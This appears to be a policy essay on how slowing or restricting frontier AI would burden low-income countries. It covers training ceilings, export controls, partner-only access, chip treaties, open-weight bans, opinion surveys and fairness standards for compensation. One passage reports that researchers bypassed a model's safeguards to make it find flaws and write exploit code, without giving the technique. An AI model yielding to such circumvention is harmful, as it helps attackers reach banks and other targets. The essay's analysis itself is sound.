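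The case that delay itself helps is strongest for countries that are now industrialising. If factory exports let a country's income grow by 6% a year, and automation abroad would cut that to 3%, a two-year delay would leave the country about 6% richer than it would otherwise be. It would keep that gain as long as the roads, skills and savings from those years stayed useful. Vietnam or Bangladesh might benefit. Malawi, which has few export factories to protect, would benefit only if it could start building them in time. But a pause in frontier AI might do little to slow factory robots.

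## How does the method of slowing AI decide who pays?

Governments and companies can slow AI by limiting what developers train, who may use the models, where chips may be shipped, or whether anyone may publish a model's parameters. Low-income countries train almost no large models and own almost no AI chips, so limits on building AI affect them little at first. But most of the AI they use runs on computers abroad, so a rule against serving foreign users can cut them off within hours.

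### A ceiling on training

A ceiling on frontier training leaves existing models in use, so a low-income country loses nothing when the ceiling takes effect. Users would probably start losing out on better everyday tools after about three years, and firms would lose out on better AI agents sooner. A health ministry waiting for AI that can run a clinic on its own would lose out from the day that AI would otherwise have arrived.

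Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to limit the computing power used in training, because inspectors can measure it.

The proposed compute thresholds would still allow much local work. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A firm in Freetown that used a billion tokens to adapt an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to Krio would need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a twentieth of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. The treaty's technical body could also allow larger training runs for medicine, so work on a malaria vaccine might go ahead unless the United States or China vetoed it.

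Waiting to impose a ceiling could shift its cost from developers to users. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, limiting new training no longer removes the danger, and governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that such monitoring was probably not yet necessary, but models have improved a lot since then. A ceiling imposed in 2028 might come with checks on ordinary use, which a small firm in Lusaka would find harder to pass than a bank in London.

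### Export controls on models

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models in one evening. Anthropic had released them on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for vetted cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

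Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same for "all users in all regions" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Programmers in Lilongwe, London and Chicago all lost Fable 5 at the same time and got it back on July 1.

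The loss was small everywhere because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also said the company's other models would stay online. A firm that had already moved its product to Fable 5 had to switch back, and few governments could have come to depend on it so quickly.

Americans lost access to Fable 5 along with foreigners only because Anthropic had no working way to tell them apart. The exceptions that followed favoured Americans. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, five days before the public got Fable 5 back.

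The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Such code could help criminals attack a bank in any country, rich or poor. But Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had a reason to play down the danger, because it wanted its product back. If its tests are right, though, the order improved safety very little, because attackers could have used another model. Anthropic then added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which is still a small inconvenience for users everywhere.

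The legal theory behind the order could harm poor countries far more than the order itself did. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export. In June it treated such access as an export and required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

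If courts uphold the theory, the US government could require licences for many other AI services. Companies might not bother to apply for licences to serve countries that bring in little revenue. On the same day, a trader there could lose a bookkeeping assistant, a software firm could lose the model behind its product, and a tax authority could lose its system for finding fraud. Chinese models would be the main substitute.

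### Access for chosen partners

Anthropic had already chosen to restrict a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The model can find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. This helps defenders fix flaws but also helps attackers break in, and no developer had a filter precise enough to block attackers without also blocking defenders. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

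Retail Banker International reported that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as a user, although Bank of America was also testing the model. British banks got access at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes further additions to the list in June, and the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the terms for the latest version.

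| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations, mostly large American technology and financial companies |
| End of April | British banks as well |
| June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| December | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists |

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need tools of this kind. For most of its partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects the most people per partner but puts small countries at a disadvantage. Malawi has about 22 million people, so an attack on every bank in the country would still affect far fewer than 100 million.

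Banks outside the list may also be easier targets. The IMF warned in May that attackers may look for regions with weaker defences, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for people who provide financial services to the poor, questions whether Glasswing's protection will reach microfinance lenders and mobile money operators.

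Some of the benefit will reach others, because partners repair software that everyone uses. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and a small lender that runs Microsoft's products gets Microsoft's fixes. But attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so a bank that installs updates late may be in more danger than before. And a partner in New York has no reason to check software that a local company wrote for a few Malawian lenders.

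Even so, a general release would probably have been worse for those lenders. Attackers would have got the model on the same day, and Anthropic has found that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A lender with two technicians could do little with a list of 500 flaws. It would gain more if the company that maintains its software had access to the model. FinDev Gateway recounts that an attack on one technology supplier in July 2024 disrupted payments at nearly 300 small Indian banks. Showing such a supplier the flaws in its software early could protect all of its customers.

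The head start is short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. On that forecast, partners that joined in April had eight to 14 months to prepare, and a bank that never got access had none. Governments not on the list face the same problem in protecting power grids and tax records. Amodei promised to work with officials to defend the United States and its allies, Computer Weekly reports, but most low-income countries are not American allies.

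In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would stop releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. This is separate from the delay in pretraining its next model. Existing users lose nothing at first, because Claude Fable 5.2 remains on sale. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

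Few people in low-income countries would have bought the next model at prices like Fable 5.2's. If a teacher's question takes 200 tokens and the answer 300, a thousand answers from Fable 5.2 cost about $14, compared with $0.30 for the chatbot that teachers in Sierra Leone used in 2024. A software firm in Nairobi that competes for foreign clients is more likely to be worse off without the new model, possibly within months.

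A release pause also treats people less equally than a ceiling does, because a ceiling keeps everyone from getting a better model. Under a release pause, a vetted laboratory in Boston may get one while a firm in Lusaka does not. Zambian patients could still benefit if the laboratory used the model to discover a drug.

### Export controls on chips

The most ambitious plan to control AI chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries, including India, Kenya and Malawi, each got a 2025 to 2027 quota of about 50,000 H100s, which were Nvidia's standard chips for training AI. Approved companies could buy more beyond the quota. Countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal.

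The administration wanted to keep China from getting chips that could train dangerous or military AI. China also obtained these chips through other countries. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports that smugglers used shell companies and false labels to bring hundreds of thousands of chips into China in 2024.

A quota of 50,000 chips would not have limited Malawi. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so filling the quota would have cost about $1.6 billion, more than a tenth of everything Malawi produces in a year. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips per buyer each year did not count towards the quota. India had more to lose, because its largest companies were planning data centres that could have used up its quota.

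The rule would have been harshest on some of the poorest countries. South Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were in the same tier as China and Russia because they are under arms embargoes. A university in Kinshasa could have expected to be refused even a few chips, which a university in Nairobi could simply have ordered.

None of this happened, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. CSIS sees a less direct risk in the remaining chip controls. Developing countries that cannot get or afford American technology may turn to China. They might pay less, but they could become dependent on Chinese suppliers and exposed to surveillance. For ordinary users in a low-income country, the main cost of chip controls would be slower price cuts for AI services, which would add up over years.

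### What a treaty would ask of countries without frontier AI

A treaty to halt superintelligence needs rules for countries that have no chance of building it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Their draft treaty therefore covers the whole world. It relies on tracking chips because large clusters of chips are much easier to find than software.

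Each member country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would report planned transfers of AI chips 14 days in advance, let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, and have a national agency enforce limits on AI research. Malawi might have nothing to register. A university with 24 H100s might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, which is harder with a poor internet connection. A firm that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

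In return, members could keep buying and using AI chips. They would pay no dues, because Executive Council members would fund the budget. They would also get whatever protection the treaty gave everyone against superintelligence. The preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, but no article requires the leading countries to share models, computing power or income.

| | A country that joins | A country that stays out |
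|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of refusal |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole council agrees | Presumption of refusal |
| Other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with authorisation |
| Renting chips or using AI services abroad | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed at first, but members could stop it |

The row on other advanced chips could matter most to ordinary people. The draft treaty defines an advanced chip so broadly that nearly every smartphone processor qualifies. It is unclear whether a finished phone would count, but on a strict reading, a country that refused to join might need permission to import phones. Scher and colleagues aim to stop superintelligence, so a final treaty would probably exempt phones, but a poor country could hardly risk refusing to join on that assumption.

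A country outside the council would gain little say by joining the treaty. The council would start with the United States and China, and could amend the treaty without other members' consent. Other members could propose changes and attend a review conference every three years. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Members could sabotage or bomb a site in any country, inside or outside the treaty, if they had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence and other measures had failed.

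*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also describes using chips as leverage. Members of its Secure Chips Agreement would promise not to use advanced chips for excessively risky training and would withhold those chips from countries that did not join. A low-income country that buys few chips would lose little from being excluded at first, but it would lose more once it wanted its own data centre.

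Chip limits could also help poor buyers. The draft treaty would let the council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, which could free memory for cheap phones. But the cap would also make AI more expensive to run, which could hurt people who already own a phone.

### Limits on publishing model weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), nobody can recall them. A criminal can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model where no company can monitor it. CSIS notes that critics of open models also cite a potential military tool that Chinese researchers built on Llama, a model published by the American company Meta. These are the main reasons to forbid publication of the most capable models.

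The qualities that make open weights dangerous also protect users in poor countries. An order like the one in June 2026 cannot switch off a model that a Kenyan firm has already downloaded. The firm can also adapt the model to Swahili without paying to train one from scratch. A health ministry can use a model without sending patients' records abroad. Even people who never download a model benefit from lower prices.

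A ban on releasing open weights would leave existing downloads in place, so the loss would start when the next open model would have come out, probably within months. If closed models kept improving during a two-year ban, the gap between open and closed models would grow from about three months to 27. If governments also capped training, the gap would stay at about three months. Limits on open weights therefore hurt poor countries most when the leading companies keep improving their models.

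A purely American ban would harm them much less, but it would also do much less for safety, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Exempting small models would reduce the harm further. A farmer's crop-disease app doesn't need frontier abilities, and small language models use less than a fifth of the energy of large ones, according to CSIS.

### Ranking the burdens

The table ranks restrictions by the burden each would place on a low-income country if it lasted two years, from heaviest to lightest. The ranking is a judgement, and it covers only what the country would forgo, without subtracting the harm it would avoid. The top row is a hypothetical case in which Washington extends its June order to all American frontier models. A ceiling that lasted 20 years would probably move to the top, because it would hold back the systems that might replace scarce doctors and engineers.

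| Restriction | Safety purpose | What a low-income country loses first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on all American frontier models | Keep dangerous abilities from foreign attackers | Remote access for users, firms and government offices | The same day |
| 2. Chip treaty, if the country stays out | Prevent superintelligence anywhere | New AI chips, and possibly phones | When the treaty takes effect |
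| 3. Ban on publishing frontier weights | Stop criminals from running models without safeguards | Cheap, private models that nobody can switch off | Within months |
| 4. Release only to chosen partners | Give defenders a head start | A chance for banks and governments to check their own software | At once for them, within months for exporting firms |
| 5. Ceiling on training | Avoid building a model that nobody can control | Better AI agents, then better everyday tools | One to three years |
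| 6. Chip register, if the country joins the treaty | Let inspectors check that members comply | Officials' time and some independence | Within 120 days |
| 7. Quotas on chip exports | Keep chips out of China | Almost nothing, unless it is under an arms embargo | At its next chip order |

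## What have poorer countries asked for, and what terms would be fair?

People and governments in poorer countries have said a lot about getting access to AI but very little about whether the leading companies should slow down. Asking for access doesn't imply opposing a pause. A farmer who wants better rain forecasts, for example, may not object to a halt in frontier training as long as the forecasts keep coming.

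### Who is hopeful about AI

Surveys usually find more enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries than in rich ones. The market research company Ipsos (2026) interviewed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between March 20 and April 3, 2026. It asked whether they agreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". The table shows the share who agreed and, in the last column, the share who thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years.

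| Country | AI products make me excited | AI products make me nervous | They have more benefits than drawbacks | They should have to disclose their use of AI | AI is likely to replace my job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 80% | 83% | 58% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 77% | 91% | 56% |
| South Africa | 68% | 53% | 66% | 78% | 46% |
| Brazil | 52% | 41% | 56% | 72% | 42% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 38% | 82% | 25% |
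| Great Britain | 29% | 62% | 38% | 85% | 22% |

Indians are about as nervous about AI as Americans but far more excited about it, even though they are more than twice as likely to expect to lose their job to it. Rich and poor countries barely differ on the one question about regulation, with large majorities everywhere wanting companies to disclose their use of AI.

Online samples are a poor guide to opinion in countries where many people are offline. Ipsos warns that its samples in 15 countries, including the first four in the table, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The Indian edition, also from Ipsos (2026), describes the 1,000 people interviewed there as affluent online consumers. If such people made up a fifth of Indian adults, and only half of everyone else saw more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure would be 56% instead of 80%. The survey covers no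 low-income countries, and India is the only lower-middle-income country in it.

Surveys with better samples find less enthusiasm for AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on nationally representative samples from 25 countries, with face-to-face interviews in places such as India, Kenya and Nigeria. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were mainly excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Concern and excitement about AI*, 2025). Excitement was not the most common answer in any country.

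About half of Brazilians told Pew they were mainly concerned, while in the Ipsos survey more Brazilians were excited than nervous. The questions and years differ, but the samples probably explain part of the contrast. Online panels tend to miss people who go online less often and people with less education. Poushter and colleagues found more concern among less frequent internet users in many countries, and among people with less education in about half of the countries.

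Telephone surveys reach more of these people. UNDP interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including Bangladesh, Comoros, Nigeria and Pakistan, and used the phone everywhere except Germany and the United States (*2025 AI Survey Methodology*). The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds* (2025) reports that about 70% of people in countries with low or medium human development scores, which combine income, health and education, expected AI to raise productivity. But none of the 21 countries is in the World Bank's poorest group either. A survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35, described by the South African technology site Stuff, did include Sierra Leone and Uganda. Nearly 80% of participants expected AI to improve their education, but there were fewer than 200 participants per country on average.

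The largest poll so far comes from the polling company Gallup and Microsoft, which sells AI. In 34 of 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). On average, 57% of respondents had never used it (ABC Color, 2026, *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA*). Gallup asks about attitudes only if a respondent has heard of AI, so in a country where few people have, the results describe a minority. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

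Opinion is more negative about AI's effect on the economy. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both employment and inequality in another 37-country survey. Many people evidently like the AI they know but worry about what it will do to their country's labour market.

The poll with the most direct question about a pause covered only rich countries. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Молотов, 2026) reports that about half of respondents in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States thought developers should pause work on more powerful AI to reduce the risks. Most American adults also think AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Ipsos statements are about "products and services", and a frontier pause would leave most of them on sale. An Indian who likes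 them might support a pause, oppose it or never have thought about it.

### What governments have asked for

Governments in poorer countries mostly want AI infrastructure, skills and a voice in the rules. Their best-known platform so far was the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from February 16 to 20, 2026. It was the first in a developing country in a series that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the change of name from "safety" to "impact" reflects a change of emphasis. Devex's *The Global South demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) describes posters promising "Welfare for all. Happiness of all" and a week of arguments about who gets to shape AI. (The Global South is a common name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.)

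Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, questioned the pace of AI development. "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," she told Devex, and she asked whose idea of the pace everyone else was accepting. Adams runs a research organisation and was not speaking for any government.

The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy treats AI mainly as a means of development. During South Africa's G20 presidency, the African Union and the G20, a group of large economies, set up a voluntary initiative to support the strategy. The initiative promotes access to computing power, training, representative data and digital infrastructure, according to *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026). Latin American countries have worked together on their own model, Latam-GPT, trained on data from the region.

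Danish works for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, but the paper gives the author's own views. Danish fears that poorer countries will end up supplying data and low-paid labour, such as labelling graphic images, while the profits go elsewhere. Only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income ones, and closing the gap by 2030 would cost an estimated $2.6–2.8 trillion. Danish calls for investment in people, active industrial policy, flexible national regulation, and leadership by developing countries in international talks. None of these concerns how fast frontier AI should advance. Danish discusses speed as a dilemma for each government, which risks exposing people to harm if it introduces AI too quickly and falling behind if it moves too slowly.

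The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, gave all 193 member states a seat. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to do so. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Its four themes were safety, opportunities, "bridging AI divides" and human rights, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a briefing for delegations on AI's latest abilities. When the UN released its scientific panel's report just before the meeting, it stressed opportunity and suggested that AI, used well, could be the most powerful engine for development.

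Most of these demands are compatible with a pause in frontier training. They conflict with restrictions that cut off foreign users, and a low ceiling on training would hinder countries that want to build their own large models. A pause negotiated only by the United States and China would not meet the demand for a voice, even if every poor country got free AI in return.

A poorer country's silence about a pause is hard to interpret. Some governments may not have considered one, and others may not want to offend the countries that supply their chips and aid. Neither side of the debate can fairly claim to speak for the silent governments.

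### Why catastrophic risk concerns poorer countries too

Some researchers from poorer countries argue that catastrophic AI risk threatens their countries too. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, the Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and colleagues argue that harm from highly capable AI would spread beyond the countries that build it. Poorer countries would also be less able to cope. An engineered disease, for example, would spread fastest where clinics are already full.

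A 1% chance that AI kills everyone means an expected loss of about 83 million lives, about 69 million of them in low- and middle-income countries, including China. Outside China, hardly anyone in these countries has any influence over the companies taking the risk.

Ordinary people share some of these fears. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. People in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive about AI's effect on society, and people in the United States and Canada the most negative, but many respondents described AI taking control as a major source of anxiety. When Gallup tested its questions about AI on 48 people in four countries, one South African called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his company and also said, "This thing is gonna kill us." Lau and Nugroho, in *How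 Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, say such mixed answers led Gallup to stop making people choose between "hopeful" and "worried".

A health minister who has a malaria epidemic to manage and only three computer specialists might reasonably leave AI risk to others. Preparing for a speculative disaster takes officials away from work that could save lives this year. But taking part in negotiations takes far fewer resources than building a national AI safety institute, and countries that stay away from the talks will find it harder to change the rules afterwards.

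### How four standards of fairness rank a pause

People who agree on the facts can disagree about whether a pause is fair, because they judge fairness by different standards. Four common ones are:

- **Total welfare:** choose whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, no matter who gets it (utilitarianism).
- **Priority to the worst off:** give their gains extra weight (the prioritarian view that Bostrom considers).
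- **A guaranteed minimum:** make sure that everyone has enough (sufficientarianism).
- **No wider gaps:** do not let the distance between rich and poor grow (a form of egalitarianism).

This example uses invented numbers and a world of one rich person and four poor people. An adequate life requires 20 points of wellbeing, which the poor people do not yet have.

| | Rich person | Each poor person | Gap |
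|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 78 | 18 | 60 |
| AI without a pause | 90 | 21 | 69 |
| Pause | 84 | 19 | 65 |
| Pause with compensation | 78 | 23 | 55 |

The rich person loses six points by paying the compensation and each poor person gains four, because the same money does more good for someone who has little. The rich person still ends up no worse off than today.

The next table ranks the three choices, first ignoring catastrophe and then assuming a 10% chance (5% with a pause) of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with zero points. The priority standard counts each poor person's points twice.

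| Standard | Ranking without the risk | Ranking with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | No pause (174), compensated pause (170), pause (160) | Compensated pause (161.5), no pause (156.6), pause (152) |
| Priority to the worst off | Compensated pause (262), no pause (258), pause (236) | Compensated pause (248.9), no pause (232.2), pause (224.2) |
| Guaranteed minimum: chance that someone falls below 20 | Compensated pause and no pause (0%), pause (100%) | Compensated pause (5%), no pause (10%), pause (100%) |
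| No wider gaps: gap if no catastrophe happens | Compensated pause (55), pause (65), no pause (69) | The same |

In this example, a pause without compensation ranks last by three of the four standards. Judged by total welfare, a pause with compensation is better than no pause if the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 4.5%. A pause without compensation is better than no pause only if that chance exceeds about 15%.

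The standard of equal gaps has a well-known flaw, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. A catastrophe that killed everyone would close the gap, so by this standard alone it would count as an improvement. The table therefore shows the gap only in a world without catastrophe. Hardly anyone judges by the gap alone, but many people care about it alongside other things.

The result under the guaranteed minimum also depends on how one measures shortfalls. An uncompensated pause is certain to leave four people short, but only by one point each unless catastrophe strikes. If the standard counts expected missing points instead, the pause does better than no pause (8.8 points versus 10), because losing everything is a much larger shortfall than one point.

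The example also assumes, more doubtfully, that poor people's deaths are smaller losses because they start with fewer points. If a catastrophe instead took 90 points from every person, rich or poor, total welfare would be 137.5 with an uncompensated pause and 129 without a pause, so even the uncompensated pause would be better. Much of the disagreement about what poor countries should want depends on whether the deaths of rich and poor people count as equal losses.

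None of the four standards covers who decides. In the original example, the rich person does best without a pause, expecting 81 points rather than the 74.1 expected under a compensated pause. Each poor person does best with the compensated pause, expecting 21.85 points rather than 18.9. There is no pause if the rich person decides alone, but the compensated pause wins four to one if all five vote.

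People usually think they may refuse a gamble even when the odds favour them. A surgeon needs the patient's consent for an operation that would probably help. Someone in Malawi who never agreed to the risk from frontier AI could therefore object to it, even if racing to develop AI raised Malawi's expected income. But nobody in Malawi consented to a pause either, and a pause would also impose a loss. The need for consent is a reason to give more countries a say, but it doesn't settle what they should decide.

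Compensation after a catastrophe also can't be relied on, because there might be nobody left to pay or receive it. So anyone who puts other people's lives at such risk has to reduce the risk or compensate them beforehand.

The ranking so far assumes that the money arrives. The share of the promised compensation that the poor need to receive, if the risk is as in the second column, depends on the standard:

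| Standard | What the pause has to achieve | Share that has to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Beat no pause | 48% |
| Priority to the worst off | Beat no pause | 32% |
| Guaranteed minimum | Bring the poor up to 20 points | 25% |
| No wider gaps | Keep the gap at today's 60 points | 50% |

So in this example, half of what rich countries promised would be just about enough. If the risk of catastrophe were smaller, they would have to deliver more to meet the standard of total welfare.

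### Sharing income, tools or computing power

Benefit-sharing arrangements give countries without frontier AI a share of its income, tools or computing power. Estimates of the money needed to make up for a pause vary as widely as forecasts of AI's effect on growth. In the IMF's high-adoption forecast, a one-year delay costs someone on $1,000 a year about $4 a year for ten years. For the roughly 650 million people in low-income countries, the total is about $2.6 billion a year. If all low- and middle-income countries except China lost the same 0.4% of their income, the total would be about $90 billion a year. If AI would have automated all work, the loss from a one-year halt would be about $33 trillion, more than any donor would pay.

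A fixed payment could cover the small loss, and a claim on future profits could cover part of the large one. Under a proposal known as the windfall clause, AI companies would commit now to give away a set share of any profits above some extraordinarily high level. Their shareholders would pay only if AI had made them immensely rich, so the promise costs little to make today. A binding contract would give the companies a reason to keep the promise, but a company could still move its profits, renegotiate or lose its market to a rival that had never signed. If the contract held, poor countries would receive a share of AI rents.

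Sharing tools costs much less. A company could give clinics and schools in low-income countries free access to its models, paying mainly for the computing power they used. It might keep this up for years to win future customers or please governments. But it could stop if its finances worsened, and an American order like the one in June 2026 could force it to stop. Publishing a model's weights would avoid this problem, since nobody would have to keep paying, but it would also make misuse easier.

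Computing power lies between the two. Africa has about 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, suggest that governments could require new data centres to reserve some capacity for universities and public agencies at a discount. The data centre's owner would pay for the discount as a condition of doing business there. A government could enforce this as long as the owner wanted to stay, but a demanding rule might send the owner to a neighbouring country. Foreign investors also build computing centres for their own reasons. Danish cites a $1 billion agreement between Ghana and the United Arab Emirates for an AI hub. Donated chips, by contrast, lose value within a few years as better chips appear, and someone has to pay for their electricity.

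Effoduh and colleagues argue that sharing AI is a legal duty, not charity, under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty that commits its members to international cooperation and to everyone's right to benefit from science. They propose four tests of an arrangement: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain the capacity to use AI themselves. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would do badly on these tests because it doesn't require anyone to share AI and gives most members little say.

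The United States has the most AI to share, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does not bind it, because it signed the treaty in 1977 and never ratified it. China has ratified the covenant, though the text doesn't specify how much any country owes.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the closest precedent for asking most of the world to forgo a dangerous technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, all members promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses (Article IV) and agreed to negotiate towards disarmament (Article VI).

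Members partly kept the promise on peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that carries out the inspections, helps poorer countries use radiation to treat cancer, find groundwater and breed crops. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle and people, by releasing sterilised males. But the agency pays for this work mainly through a voluntary fund with a target of around €90 million a year, which is less than two cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries.

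The record on nuclear power is worse. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of sensitive technology. They had good security reasons, but many developing countries saw the restrictions as a broken promise. Africa still has only one working nuclear power station, at Koeberg in South Africa. It opened in the 1980s, when South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was secretly making bombs. In 2008 the exporting countries exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade, although it had never joined the treaty. So countries outside the treaty sometimes got as much as those that had kept its rules.

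The nuclear powers kept paying because they needed other countries to go on accepting inspections, but the arrangement was weak because they decided each year how much to give. Poor countries would have even less leverage in negotiations over AI. Egypt or Brazil could plausibly have built a bomb, so their restraint gave them leverage, while Malawi has no frontier model to give up. Countries that host data centres or supply essential minerals, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, would have more to bargain with. A poor country's main bargaining asset might be its vote, if the leading powers wanted a treaty that looked legitimate.

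An AI treaty could improve on the nuclear one by giving the benefits the same legal force as the restrictions. For example, members might have to open their chip registers to inspectors only in years when the promised money and access had arrived. This would give the leading countries a reason to deliver both on time, but carrying out the threat would be dangerous, since the work the treaty is meant to prevent could go undetected without inspections.

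### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators faced a problem more like Malawi's. The countries that had done least to cause warming were often the most exposed to it, and they wanted to use more energy. The UN climate convention of 1992 therefore adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every country has to help, but those that contributed more to the problem and have more money have to do more.

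Applied to AI, the principle would limit the companies and countries that create frontier risk, and leave others free to adopt existing AI and train smaller models. The United States, other rich countries and probably China would pay for inspections and compensation. The principle fits AI better than climate in one way, because it is much easier to establish who is responsible when a handful of companies train frontier models than when almost everyone burns some fuel. A country such as India would be the hard case, because it is poor on average but may want to build a frontier model. An exemption based on income alone could move the dangerous work there.

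Climate negotiators faced the same difficulty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on emissions for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, partly because China and India had no binding limits. Canada joined but later withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let members set their own targets, which brought in almost every country but weakened the commitments.

Rich countries also promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. They reached that sum in 2022, two years late, mostly with loans. The money came largely from budgets that parliaments and donors revise every year, and there was no penalty for missing the target. An AI compensation fund of $90 billion a year would be about the same size, and its donors would have the same temptation to count loans, old aid and company discounts. The fund would also have to start much sooner,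 because a payment that arrives two years late is little help with a one-year pause unless it covers losses that come later.

The treaty that protects the ozone layer worked better. Developing countries got an extra ten years to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals, and a fund paid their agreed extra costs. Rich countries have topped up the fund every three years since the early 1990s. The treaty's costs were small and easy to measure, factories got money for specific changes, and donors needed those changes to protect their own citizens from ultraviolet light. The income that Malawi loses when a frontier model arrives late is much harder to measure, and compensating Malawi for it would not make the donors safer.

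Payments would be more reliable if they did not depend on a yearly vote. If buyers spent $200 billion a year on AI chips, a levy of 1.3% would raise the $2.6 billion that the smaller forecast implies for low-income countries. A register of chips would make the levy easy to collect. A climate adaptation fund raised about $200 million from a similar 2% levy on certain carbon credits before their price collapsed.

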